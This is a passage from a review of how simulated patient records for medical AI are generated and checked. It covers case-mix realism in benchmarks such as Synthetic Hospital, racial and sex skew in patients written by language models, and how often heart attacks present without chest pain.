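SynthAgent, from the Toronto company Klick Health, deals with the narrower problem of obesity with mental illness. Its program draws each patient's combination of illnesses before a language model writes anything. Each patient belongs to one of five groups, with obesity either alone or together with depression, an anxiety disorder, social phobia or binge eating disorder. Aghaee and colleagues took the probabilities from US health surveys and other population statistics. If 4% of the target population had both obesity and depression, the program could draw that group 4% of the time instead of calculating the overlap from two separate rates.

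A chain of language-model agents then turns the draw into a patient. The first agent finds the most similar person in a small set of participants from a national health survey, and the three most similar histories in a set of insurance claims. It condenses these matches into a blueprint. Other agents write the full profile, add details from published case reports, look for contradictions and correct them.

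Aghaee and colleagues extracted the records of 70,000 people with obesity-related claims, but the matching step chose from only 20 of them, along with ten survey participants. The study created 30 blueprints with three claims histories each, so each of the 20 histories was used for four or five patients on average. Published case reports are also an odd source of typical detail, because doctors tend to write up unusual patients.

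The five groups also cover only part of the comorbidity. None of them combines two mental illnesses, although *Validating methods for inferring co-occurring diseases* (Marchi, Schmiegel and colleagues, 2026) gives depression and anxiety as a standard example of conditions that occur together. The group probabilities don't determine how symptoms combine within depression, either. The language model adds other illnesses. Its sample patient is a 51-year-old respiratory therapist with obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol, sleep apnoea, acid reflux, arthritis of the knee, insomnia and attention deficit disorder. He is believable, but the survey probabilities don't determine how common patients like him should be.

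Extending the method to many diseases would be difficult. Marchi and colleagues built a general framework for simulating patients with several diseases. A designer can specify how common each disease is, how strongly the diseases are linked and how patient characteristics affect them, but these targets can conflict. For example, if old age makes one disease more likely and another less likely, it may be impossible to also make the two positively correlated.

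Aghaee and colleagues had each of four language models write profiles from the same 30 blueprints, and GPT-4o scored the 120 profiles out of 100 for completeness, consistency and medical plausibility. Profiles by GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged about 76, those by Gemini 2.5 Pro 71 and those by DeepSeek-R1 68. Medical histories scored close to 100, but laboratory values scored between 52 and 61. These scores reflect how realistic another language model found each record, and the researchers acknowledge that their work lacks external clinical validation. They did not check whether their patients matched a real population, and 30 blueprints would have been too few to test the proportions. In a sample that small, a group that should make up 10% of patients could easily appear anywhere from zero to six times.

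### Records that are too tidy

Even with correct proportions, records built from medical knowledge would be more orderly than real ones. The Tsinghua team calls this "idealization bias" and describes it as its method's main limitation.

The evidence comes from four senior physicians, who judged whether records were written by people or by AI. They judged the synthetic records to be human-written 60.7% of the time and the real ones 75.0% of the time. If the 112 judgements were split evenly between synthetic and real records, which fits these percentages (34 of 56 and 42 of 56), the physicians were right 57% of the time, close to the 53% in a similar test by *Synthetic Hospital*. The paper calls the difference between the synthetic and real records slight, but the sample is too small to establish that, since the true gap could be anything from about zero to 30 points.

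According to *Patient-Zero*, the physicians tended to take complete, logical records for human work and messy, incomplete ones for AI output, which led them to judge a quarter of the real records to be AI-generated. One physician complained that a real record mentioned stopping a drug for three days without naming the drug. In a separate rating, the synthetic records averaged 4.00 out of 5 for completeness and the real ones 3.15. So a generator can do well with expert judges by producing records that are less like real ones.

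Some of this mess comes from how the chart was written rather than from the patient. A hurried doctor may leave out the name of a drug that the patient could easily give if asked. A patient agent has to answer questions about things the original doctor never wrote down, so it arguably needs a fuller record than a real chart.

The checking model can also make the illness itself too tidy, which is more worrying. In one example, the program specified a 76-year-old man with "mild" colorectal cancer, and the language model gave him a localised tumour, months of rectal bleeding, anaemia, fatigue and slight weight loss. The checking model rejected him because early cancer typically causes few or no symptoms, and it had the record rewritten. But a small tumour that bleeds for months can cause anaemia, so such a patient could exist. Like Agent Hospital's quality check, this one may remove patients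 who differ from the typical picture.

When the team removed the checker, the records became more repetitive and mentioned a narrower range of medical terms. This is evidence that checking doesn't make the wording monotonous. It doesn't show whether unusual forms of a disease remain after checking, since textbook cases can also differ widely in their wording.

### Training on the synthetic patients

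The team also tested whether the records are useful for training. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on the records with reinforcement learning, then gave it 200 questions from MedQA and 200 from the medical part of MMLU, both multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Training | MedQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 69.5% |
| On real records | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| On synthetic records | 85.0% | 83.0% |

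The gain on MedQA is 48 questions out of 200, which is far too large to be due to chance. Results with the synthetic records were three questions better than with the real ones on MedQA and five worse on MMLU. The two are therefore about equally good for this purpose, which is useful for a hospital that can't share its records.

This result is weak evidence about whether the synthetic patients have a realistic distribution. Real and synthetic records differ in completeness and probably in their mix of patients, but these differences barely affect the exam scores. This is most likely because multiple-choice questions test medical knowledge and reasoning, which training on either kind of record can improve. Reinforcement learning may also have improved the model's use of its existing knowledge. The training method seems to matter a great deal, because when another group fine-tuned the same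 model in *Tug of Watts* (2026), its MedQA score rose only from 65.8% to 68.5%.

Scores for the same model can also differ widely between papers, even those from the same lab. *Patient-Zero* reports a MedQA score of 62.5% for Med42-v2-8B, a small medical model, while *DOCTOR-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 77.5%. This 15-point gap is ten times the 1.5-point difference between synthetic and real records. A better test of realism would be to train the same model separately on two synthetic sets that differ only in their mix of patients, then compare the results on real cases.

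## Synthetic Hospital: patients assembled from exam questions

Synthetic Hospital, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, has 1,268 patients who make 5,602 visits between them. Every visit started as a practice question in the style of the US medical licensing exam, so exam writers decided what is wrong with the patients. The models under test read patients' charts instead of talking to a patient agent, then list the diagnoses, summarise the history or find evidence.

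### From separate questions to one patient

Park and colleagues began with 7,003 questions, each about one person with a medical problem. Kimi 2.5, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, extracted the diagnoses and symptoms. An ordinary program then grouped the questions into patients, using three conditions:

- The people in the questions have the same sex and similar ages. The allowed gap is two years for children and rises to ten years for people over 60.
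- Their smoking and drinking habits don't contradict each other.
- They share a diagnosis, which can be the correct answer or another illness that the question mentions.

All of a patient's questions must agree on age, sex and habits, but each needs to share a diagnosis with only one of the others. The program left out 1,401 questions because it found no match for them or couldn't extract an age and sex from the text.

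Patients with only acute diagnoses get at most three visits, those with chronic disease in one organ system up to five, and those with chronic disease in several systems up to eight. The 331 patients with eight visits make up about a quarter of all patients but account for 47% of the visits.

Kimi then adds details to connect the visits into one patient's history. It invents a profile with an occupation, a family history and regular medicines, puts the visits in order, and usually opens the later ones with a sentence or two about what happened before. It is instructed to keep every clinical detail of each original question.

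The paper's running example is a 58-year-old man with type 2 diabetes. His three visits come from exam questions about three different men, one aged 52 and two aged 58, who all had diabetes and acute kidney injury. He first arrives at the emergency department with a perforated appendix and septic shock. Eight months later he returns confused and very thirsty because his blood sugar has risen dangerously high. Eight months after that he is in intensive care with respiratory failure.

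Some real patients are this unlucky, so the chart is believable. But one in 19 visits in the benchmark is to intensive care, a rate that would be highly unusual in a general population.

The man's profile also lists an earlier operation to remove his appendix, which makes the perforated appendix odd. The remaining stump can become inflamed, but this is rare. More likely, Kimi was given all three cases when it wrote the profile and recorded the operation as already done. The benchmark's reference answer for his abdominal scan includes stump appendicitis, so the oddity has carried over into one of the test tasks.

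### The case mix compared with Synthea's

Park and colleagues compared the benchmark's diagnoses with those in its source questions and in 11,481 patients from Synthea, the rule-based generator calibrated to population statistics. They sorted the diagnoses by chapter of ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. Before the analysis they registered three expectations: the benchmark would resemble its source questions, differ from Synthea and preserve well-known combinations of diseases. All three held. The table gives nine of the 21 chapters:

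| Share of diagnoses | Synthetic Hospital | Source questions | Synthea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health status and routine contacts | 9.3% | 2.9% | 56.8% |
| Hormones and metabolism | 13.8% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| Heart and circulation | 12.6% | 9.6% | 1.4% |
| Mental and behavioural | 6.0% | 6.7% | 9.4% |
| Infections | 5.5% | 7.5% | 0.1% |
| Digestive system | 5.2% | 5.4% | 9.9% |
| Tumours | 5.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
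| Respiratory system | 4.4% | 4.3% | 7.9% |
| Congenital disorders | 1.9% | 3.9% | 0.1% |

To measure the overall distance, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

Here p and q are a chapter's shares in the two sets, and m is the average of p and q. The divergence was 0.029 between the benchmark and its source questions, 0.326 between the benchmark and Synthea, and 0.436 between the source questions and Synthea. The order of the chapters by size was more similar than one would expect from these divergences. The benchmark's rank correlation, which would be 1 for an identical order, was 0.83 with the source questions and 0.70 with Synthea.

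More than half of Synthea's diagnoses are in the chapter for check-ups and other entries that aren't diseases, which makes its share of every disease look small. Leaving out that chapter and rescaling the others reduces the benchmark's divergence from Synthea from 0.33 to about 0.22, and circulatory disease becomes about four times as common in the benchmark as in Synthea, instead of nine times. The two sets still differ a lot in their diseases, but less than the published figures suggest.

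These figures are also shares of diagnoses, not prevalence. Synthea's patients have about 35 recorded conditions each, so a 1.4% share for circulatory disease still means roughly one such record for every two patients. Synthea has errors of its own, so how far a dataset differs from Synthea is only a rough guide to how far it differs from a real population.

The close match with the source questions was almost guaranteed, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, because the patients are made from those questions. Among the small differences, congenital disorders fell by half and tumours by almost a third, while metabolic and circulatory disease became more common. The linking rule probably explains part of this. Diabetes and high blood pressure appear in all sorts of questions, so those questions are easy to link, whereas a question about a rare malformation may share a diagnosis with no other.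 Grouping the questions therefore seems to have moved the case mix away from rare diseases and towards common chronic ones.

### Ten pairs of diseases

For the third expectation, Park and colleagues calculated odds ratios for ten pairs of diseases known to occur together. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two diseases are unrelated.

| Pair | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Alcoholic liver disease and varices (swollen veins, usually in the gullet) | 100.2 |
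| Chronic obstructive lung disease and respiratory failure | 70.4 |
| High cholesterol or other blood fats and coronary artery disease | 21.6 |
| Atrial fibrillation and ischaemic stroke | 16.0 |
| Type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease | 14.3 |
| High blood pressure and chronic kidney disease | 11.9 |
| High blood pressure and heart failure | 9.4 |
| Type 2 diabetes and coronary artery disease | 5.2 |
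| Obesity and sleep apnoea | 4.6 |
| Chronic kidney disease and anaemia | 4.1 |

All ten odds ratios are well above 1, so the patients are more realistic than they would be if a program had drawn each disease independently. But the paper gives no odds ratios from real patients for comparison, and a positive association is a weak test of realism. *Comorbidity profile of patients with concurrent diagnoses of asthma and COPD* used German data to examine 1,060 other disorders in people with both lung diseases. Most were significantly more common than in the control group, and only seven were significantly less common. A harder test for the benchmark would include pairs of diseases that should be unrelated.

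Some of the association may also come from how the patients were assembled. In real records, people with more visits collect more diagnoses, which can make unrelated diseases look connected. *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* calls this "informed presence" bias. The bias may explain why *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data* found a stronger link between asthma and diabetes in young adults' records than in health surveys.

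Synthetic Hospital's patients have between two and eight visits, so the same bias applies. If two unrelated diseases each had a 5% chance of appearing at any visit, the benchmark's actual numbers of visits would give them an odds ratio of about 1.4, far too small to explain ratios above 4. However, the benchmark gives the most visits to patients with several chronic diseases, which would strengthen the bias for pairs like these.

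The odds ratio of 100 for alcoholic liver disease and varices partly reflects a real association. Heavy drinking can scar the liver, which raises the pressure in nearby veins until they swell into varices. Grissa, Rasmussen and colleagues (2020), in *Alcoholic liver disease*, found that varices were strongly over-represented among Danish patients with alcoholic cirrhosis, the advanced form of this scarring.

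Exam questions probably exaggerate the connection, though. Because a question is short, its writer may mention a patient's drinking only because it points to varices. *Comorbidities and Outcome of Alcoholic and Non-Alcoholic Liver Cirrhosis in Taiwan* found in real patient data that only 5.3% of patients with alcoholic cirrhosis had a record of varices that hadn't bled, compared with 9.2% of patients whose cirrhosis had other causes.

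The odds ratio alone can't show how much the benchmark exaggerates. It would be about 100 if varices occurred in half the patients with alcoholic liver disease and 1% of everyone else, and over 100 if they occurred in 5.3% and 0.05%, respectively. A doctor agent should expect varices in patients with alcoholic liver disease much more often in the first population than in the second.

The paper gives no counts, so the figure may also be based on very few patients. If, for example, 12 patients had alcoholic liver disease and six of them had varices, one more case of varices among the 12 could raise the ratio to about 136, and one fewer could lower it to about 73.

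### Which claims the case mix supports

Park and colleagues chose this case mix to test models' diagnostic ability. If 57% of the entries were routine contacts, most of the questions would reveal little about that ability. This is a good defence for claims about how models handle these particular charts. The best model scored 0.73 out of 1 for listing patients' diagnoses, and even the best summaries left out almost half of the key findings, which are real weaknesses however common the diseases are.

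The models' ranking is less certain. The top four scored within 0.06 of each other on diagnosis, so a different mix of diseases could easily change their order.

The defence doesn't cover claims about how often a model would be right in a hospital, or whether it gives common and rare diseases appropriate weight. Park and colleagues accept much of this, warning against reading the benchmark's frequencies as epidemiology and saying it is no substitute for population-calibrated records in training. But they also release a training set of 800 of the patients, which has the case mix of an exam, with 7,619 tasks that a program can score for reinforcement learning.

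Some evidence suggests that results on exam material transfer poorly to real records. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) paired each MedQA question with ten real doctors' notes that involved the same diagnosis or drug. GPT-4 scored 71% on the exam questions, compared with 54% for Meta's Llama 3, but only 28% on the notes, compared with 48% for Llama 3. GPT-4 was also barely more accurate on notes matched to questions it had answered correctly (29%) than on the notes overall (28%).

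These models are now old, and GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which complicates the comparison. Synthetic Hospital's tasks also don't offer a list of possible answers, which removes one likely cause of the gap. But another likely cause remains, because exam cases contain far fewer medical details than real notes do. Alaa and colleagues propose that every benchmark come with explicit claims, which hospitals would then test against their own records. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, similarly warns that claims are poorly supported when a test is only weakly linked to the ability it is meant to measure.

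### Why checking charts can't reveal a wrong case mix

The main evidence for Synthetic Hospital's realism is that physicians scored 53% (95% confidence interval 43% to 63%) at telling its charts from real ones. To make the comparison fair, Park and colleagues paired each of the five real charts with a synthetic chart of similar length from the same area of medicine, about a patient of the same sex and similar age. The real and synthetic charts therefore had nearly the same case mix, so the physicians could not use differences in case mix to tell them apart.

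A larger test without the pairing wouldn't solve the problem if physicians still judged one chart at a time. If someone took 1,000 real hospital charts, removed most of the infections and copied the heart attacks until they made up half the charts, the case mix would be badly wrong. But physicians looking for fakes would find none, because every chart would still be real.

A language model that judges records one at a time has the same limitation. *OpenHospital* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated hospital with 12,000 patient records, which a language model wrote from reference material on 583 diseases and 467 pairs of diseases that occur together. Another model, GPT-5.2, checked whether symptoms fitted diagnoses and whether histories unfolded in a sensible order, and the records scored an average of 4.41 out of 5.

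This is evidence of record-level realism, though only as judged by another language model. The list of 467 pairs improves coverage because it determines which combinations can appear, but it doesn't set how often they do. Liu and colleagues mention epidemiological constraints on the patients but report no comparison with real prevalence. They also measured how varied the records were across the whole set, but records can vary widely even if they all describe heart attacks. Doctor agents that practised on the records improved their diagnostic accuracy from 48% to 57%, but the consistency score can't show whether they improved on the diseases most common in hospitals.

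The opposite failure, realistic overall statistics but inconsistent individual records, also occurs. In *From Statistical Fidelity to Clinical Consistency*, Zhou, Catic and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on real hospital records, and its output reproduced the frequencies of clinical events almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). But three clinicians who reviewed 20 of the synthetic records found inconsistencies in 45% to 60% of them.

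The results depended heavily on how the clinicians read the records. Two of them looked mainly for a coherent story, and their realism scores for real and synthetic records didn't differ significantly. The other checked details, such as whether laboratory values fitted the diagnoses, and accepted all 20 real records but only eight of the synthetic ones. So a result near chance, like Synthetic Hospital's, may partly reflect what the physicians looked for. This also applies to *Patient-Zero*, whose physicians tended to take tidy records for human work.

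Checking records one by one can even make the case mix worse. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to discard implausible records. A model trained on the rest predicted the length of hospital stays slightly less well than one trained on real records, and they attribute this to the loss of extreme cases. The quality checks in Agent Hospital and *Patient-Zero* could have a similar effect.

*Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints* (Bazgir, Nasir and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example. The team's benchmark, built at the software company Oracle from Synthea patients, tests whether AI agents can spot overdue care. For 39% of its patients, the records didn't contain enough information to judge any item of care. The team reduced this share to 3% by filling in many of the gaps, but it was 30% in the real comparison group, so the fuller records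 were less realistic in this respect. On the team's overall measure, the average difference from the real group rose from 9.7 to 30.7. Both versions had passed the benchmark's existing performance checks.

Finding such errors requires comparing frequencies across the whole set with those in real data. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) trained a generator on real health records and made this comparison for 3.7 million synthetic patients. Common diagnoses, drugs and procedures appeared about as often as in the real data, but rare ones tended to appear too often. This error can't be detected from a single chart, because any one patient could plausibly have a rare disease.

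## Race and sex in patients written by language models

Race and sex are among the easiest attributes to check across a set of patients. Researchers use a language model to generate many patients with the same disease, then compare the share of each race and sex with published figures for real patients. This tests the step that Agent Hospital leaves to its language model, which is generating a person to fit a given disease.

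The method comes from Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*. They chose 18 conditions, including some that are about equally common in all groups, such as COVID-19, and some that are known to differ between groups, such as multiple sclerosis. They wrote ten differently worded prompts and ran each one 100 times for every condition, producing 1,000 patients per condition. They compared these patients with US figures from the medical literature.

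GPT-4 greatly exaggerated known racial and sex differences in disease rates. Of its 1,000 patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, 966 were Black and 810 were Black women. About a third of real US patients with the disease are Black. Among the multiple sclerosis patients whose sex GPT-4 gave, 96% were women, compared with about 76% in reality. For COVID-19 and colon cancer, which affect the sexes about equally, it mostly described men. Hispanic and Asian patients were generally too rare, except in hepatitis B and tuberculosis, where they were too common. Zack and colleagues warned against training other models on such cases, as simulated hospitals do.

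### The 2026 audit

In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the audit with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. With the same 18 conditions, ten prompts and 100 runs, the two models wrote 36,000 vignettes (short case descriptions) in total. The prompts specified a US population.

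For each condition, the researchers subtracted each group's share of real patients from its share of generated patients. If 40% of real patients with HIV were Black but 60% of generated ones were, the error would be +20 percentage points. The table gives the median error across the 18 conditions, with the range in brackets.

| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
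| White | −8.2 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 (−26 to +53) |
| Asian | −4.6 (−37 to 0) | −4.4 (−35 to +47) |
| Women | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

GPT-4's median error for Black patients had been +15 points. The largest error in the new audit was +81, which means Black people made up less than a fifth of the real patients with that condition and more than four fifths of the generated ones.

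o3-mini was off by more than 20 points on the share of at least one racial group in 14 of the 18 conditions (78%), DeepSeek-R1 in 16 (89%) and GPT-4 in 12 (67%). On the shares of men and women, o3-mini was off by that much in 10 conditions, and DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 in 12 each. Overall, the reasoning models were no better than GPT-4, and they seem to have been worse on race.

Both models exaggerated the share of whichever sex has a disease more often, so they didn't underrepresent women in every disease, even though the medians for women were negative. Men are the majority, often a narrow one, in at least 11 of the 18 conditions, according to US figures that Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compiled for *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*. A list with more autoimmune diseases, which mostly affect women, could have made the medians positive.

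Docking and colleagues found that fewer than 0.1% of the vignette pairs they compared were near-duplicates, so the wording varied a great deal even where the patients' race hardly varied.

### Typical patients instead of random ones

Docking and colleagues suggest that the models may be describing a typical patient instead of drawing one at random. They read the reasoning behind 20 randomly chosen DeepSeek-R1 vignettes. When choosing a patient's race or sex, the model used phrases such as "more prevalent in" but did not refer to actual rates.

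A disease can be more prevalent in one group even though most patients belong to another. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 130 are Black, and high blood pressure affects 40% of the Black adults and 30% of the others. Then 52 Black adults and 261 others have it. The Black share of patients is:

P(Black | disease) = P(disease | Black) × P(Black) / P(disease) = 0.40 × 0.13 / 0.313 ≈ 17%

If a model has learned only that high blood pressure is "more prevalent in Black adults", it may make its patient Black. That is reasonable for a single teaching case, but if the model does the same in 1,000 separate requests, nearly all the patients will be Black instead of 17%. In Huang and colleagues' audit of seven open models, Black people made up 77% of the patients with high blood pressure written by 01.AI's Yi-34B, compared with a real US share of about 15%.

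For a "typical" patient, the models seem to choose a group that they associate with the disease. They can't simply be choosing the most common group, because most real US patients with high blood pressure are White.

The best evidence that language models choose the most likely option too often comes from outside medicine. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It chose A in all 200 separate calls, even though it correctly gave 70% and 30% when asked to describe the distribution in a single call.

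The training that teaches models to follow instructions appears to make this worse. Jang and colleagues measured how far a model's answers were from the target, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. For the open model OLMo-2, the average distance rose from 0.24 before this training to 0.44 after its last stage, increasing at each stage. Adjusting temperature, the usual setting for randomness, did not solve the problem. Zack and colleagues also found that changing GPT-4's temperature made little difference to the patients it wrote.

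Docking and colleagues also suggest that writing out the reasoning may strengthen stereotypes. This is possible, but o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 differ from GPT-4 in many other ways, and they made errors on sex no more often than GPT-4 did. Running one model with and without reasoning would be a better test.

### A male default

Picking a typical patient doesn't explain all the errors. Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, is equally common in men and women, so neither sex is typical. The larger models in Huang and colleagues' audit still made most of these patients men:

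| Share of men | Real US patients | Qwen-14B | Llama 2-13B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huntington's disease | 50.0% | 75.1% | 91.1% | 78.1% |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 51.0% | 97.8% | 94.2% | 92.0% |
| High blood pressure | 52.2% | 97.3% | 95.7% | 93.8% |
| Multiple sclerosis | 24.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 21.5% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 25.9% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% |

These models seem to write a man unless they strongly associate the disease with women, and they also default to men when the prompt names no disease. *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* (Veenhuizen and O'Malley, 2025) asked two OpenAI models for 250 British patients each. Judging by first names, 65% of one model's patients and 93% of the other's were men. The second model used only nine different full names, and 211 of its patients had the surname Smith. Neither model produced anyone under 25 or over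 56.

Errors on race are less predictable. Yi-34B made 77% of its patients with high blood pressure Black, compared with only 1% for the smaller Yi-6B. Correcting every model's output by the same amount would therefore make some sets of patients less realistic, so designers have to measure the skew of the model they use.

Huang and colleagues also report that larger models exaggerated sex differences more, although the trend was not statistically significant. Men made up 47% of the patients with high blood pressure written by the smallest Qwen model, 93% of those written by the middle one and 97% of those written by the largest. But the smallest model often left out a patient's race or sex, so its more balanced figures may partly reflect poor output.

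Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, searched a small open model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, for where it encodes a patient's sex. Women made up 98% of the sarcoidosis patients the model generated, compared with about 64% in reality. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the word "Male", amplified it, and inserted it at one layer while the model processed the name of the disease. The model then made every patient a man. This suggests that it links sex to the disease before it starts generating the patient's description. The encoding of race was spread over more of the network and was harder to change. The intervention alone doesn't correct the bias, because it replaces a set of patients who are almost all women with one that is all men.

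### Limits of the audits

The comparison between GPT-4 and the reasoning models is rough, because Docking and colleagues took GPT-4's results from the earlier paper instead of running the model again. Their prompts also mentioned the United States. If this had any effect, it should have brought the patients closer to US figures, but Zack and colleagues had found that it changed little for GPT-4. Both reasoning models date from early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

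The racial categories are coarse. They include "Hispanic" as a race and omit Native American and multiracial patients. The real figures are imperfect too. For example, Huang and colleagues' source for infection of the heart valves covers deaths from the disease, and patients who die may differ from those who survive. These problems could shift a result by several points but are unlikely to explain a median error of 44 points.

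Most of the evidence concerns the United States. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) applied the method to three Chinese models, which wrote 9,000 cases of high blood pressure, diabetes and hepatitis B. Its prompts also asked for each patient's education, income and health insurance, which the American audits didn't cover.

None of these audits trained a doctor agent on the skewed patients, so they can't measure how much harm the skew does. Some evidence suggests that the same associations can affect diagnosis. Zack and colleagues gave GPT-4 a case of a sexually active teenager with a sore throat caused by mononucleosis, and changed only the patient's race and sex. GPT-4 ranked mononucleosis first every time for White patients, but only 84% of the time for Black men and 64% for Hispanic and Asian men. In the other runs for these men, it ranked gonorrhoea first. If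 the same model writes the patients and plays the doctor, both roles may share such associations, and the simulation would be less likely to expose the error.

Some newer models diagnose different groups more consistently. *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)* (Xing and Gouliev, 2026) compared how five models ranked the correct diagnoses for patients of different races. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 showed no significant differences in 60 comparisons, while Grok 3 showed eight, about three of which could be due to chance. With only ten runs per group, the test could easily have missed small differences. But GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 got the racial mix wrong when they wrote patients, so a model that diagnoses different groups consistently may not generate a realistic population.

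### Correcting the proportions

Prompting models to make patients' race and sex more realistic has had mixed results. When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider how common a disease is in each group, the mix of patients barely changed. When they told it to avoid bias, it produced too many women and Black patients across all the diseases. In their review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) found that six of the seven studies that tried to reduce bias reported success, including one that repeatedly changed the prompt to get more diverse patients from GPT-3.5. But more diverse patients don't necessarily match a real population.

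Docking and colleagues propose telling models to follow epidemiological distributions. Xing and Gouliev gave such an instruction to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Llama 3.3, and had each write 100 patients for each of ten diseases. The racial mix was significantly wrong for every model and every disease. They did not test the models without the instruction, so it may still have helped somewhat.

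Even exact percentages in the prompt may not produce the intended mix of patients. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked models to describe people for an image generator, one person per call, with a stated target of 50.5% women. Four of the five models listed in the results described women 97% to 100% of the time. The prompts were for people in coats rather than patients, which may be why the default was female here. Simulated patients pose the same difficulty, because a model without access to its earlier answers can meet the target only by choosing at random each time.

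Docking and colleagues also suggest showing the model its previous cases so that it can vary the next one. Zhao and colleagues' other tests give some reason to doubt that this would work. The researchers asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 1,000 random values from each of 15 standard probability distributions. When the models produced all the values in one response, and could therefore see their earlier ones, the median model passed the statistical test for only about one of the 15 distributions. When each value came from a separate call, ten of the 11 models passed for none.

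Drawing patients' attributes with ordinary code, as *Patient-Zero* does, is more reliable than letting the model choose them. To create 1,000 patients with multiple sclerosis, a program could label about 758 as women and 242 as men, and the model would write one record for each label. The model then follows an instruction about each patient instead of making a random choice. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) uses this approach for hospital discharge letters. Its program draws over 50 attributes for some letters and makes diagnoses depend on age and sex.

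A designer can also generate a large pool of patients and select a set with the right proportions. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (2026) tests this on simulated patients, aiming for equal numbers from areas at each of four levels of social vulnerability. Selection works only if the pool contains enough patients from every group. GPT-4's 1,000 patients with sarcoidosis included at most 34 who weren't Black. A designer who wanted to match the real share of Black patients, about a third, could keep only about 51 of the 1,000.

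Patients with the right demographic labels can still have unrealistic symptoms. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) found that depression scores were too high in every group it could compare with national data.

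## Heart attacks without chest pain: atypical presentations

A simulated patient can have a realistic age, sex and race and still have symptoms that match the textbook too closely. A disease has an atypical presentation when the patient lacks its usual symptoms or has unusual ones. *Enhancing Healthcare LLM Trust with Atypical Presentations Recalibration* (2024) includes a shortage of the features commonly listed in medical textbooks as one sign of an atypical case. A generator like Agent Hospital's, which writes symptoms from a reference article, will therefore tend to produce typical cases.

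Heart attacks are a good example because their textbook symptom, chest pain, is well known, and US hospitals have recorded how often it was absent among more than a million heart attack patients.

### How many heart attacks are painless

*Prevalence, clinical characteristics, and mortality among patients with myocardial infarction* (Canto, Shlipak and colleagues, 2000) covers 434,877 confirmed heart attacks at 1,674 US hospitals. About 33% of the patients had no chest pain when they arrived. These patients averaged 74 years old, compared with 67 for those with pain.

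The study gives the make-up of the two groups, which is enough to work out the rates. About 46,400 of the patients without pain had diabetes, as did 74,300 of those with pain, so 38% of all the patients with diabetes had no chest pain. The same calculation gives the other figures:

| Patients with a heart attack | Share without chest pain |
|---|---|
| Men | 29% |
| Women | 39% |
| Without diabetes | 31% |
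| With diabetes | 38% |
| Without earlier heart failure | 29% |
| With earlier heart failure | 51% |

These factors overlap. Among 1.14 million patients from the same registry, Canto, Rogers and colleagues found no chest pain in 42.0% of women and 30.7% of men (*Association of age and sex with myocardial infarction symptom presentation*, 2012). After adjustment for other differences, women under 45 had 30% higher odds of having no pain than men of the same age, but from age 75 the gap was only 3%. The effect of diabetes also shrank after adjustment among 5,900 German patients in *Do patients with diabetes with new onset acute myocardial infarction present with different symptoms than non-diabetic patients?*. A generator that gave every woman or every diabetic a painless heart attack would still be stereotyping patients.

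Painless heart attacks are also more dangerous. In the 2000 study, doctors had diagnosed the heart attack by admission in 22% of patients without pain and 50% of those with it. Among patients without pain, 23.3% died in hospital, compared with 9.3% of those with pain.

The share isn't always one third, though. *Clinical profile of acute myocardial infarction* (de Barros e Silva, Soeiro and colleagues, 2026) found that only 4.8% of 3,501 Brazilian patients had neither chest pain nor upper abdominal pain, and another 5.4% had upper abdominal pain alone. The share with neither varied with who recorded the symptoms, from 3.2% in emergency doctors' notes to 11.0% when cardiologists assessed patients by video or phone, although the cardiologists' patients came later and were somewhat older.

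The Brazilian patients were about seven years younger on average than the American ones, and their study included only heart attacks caused by disease in the heart's arteries. Patients are less likely to report chest discomfort when another acute illness deprives the heart of oxygen, according to the *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (2026). Both registries also leave out heart attacks that nobody recognised, which are probably painless more often than the rest. The American figure is better documented, but a designer who wanted the right number for a particular hospital would have to measure it there.

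### Mostly male heart patients

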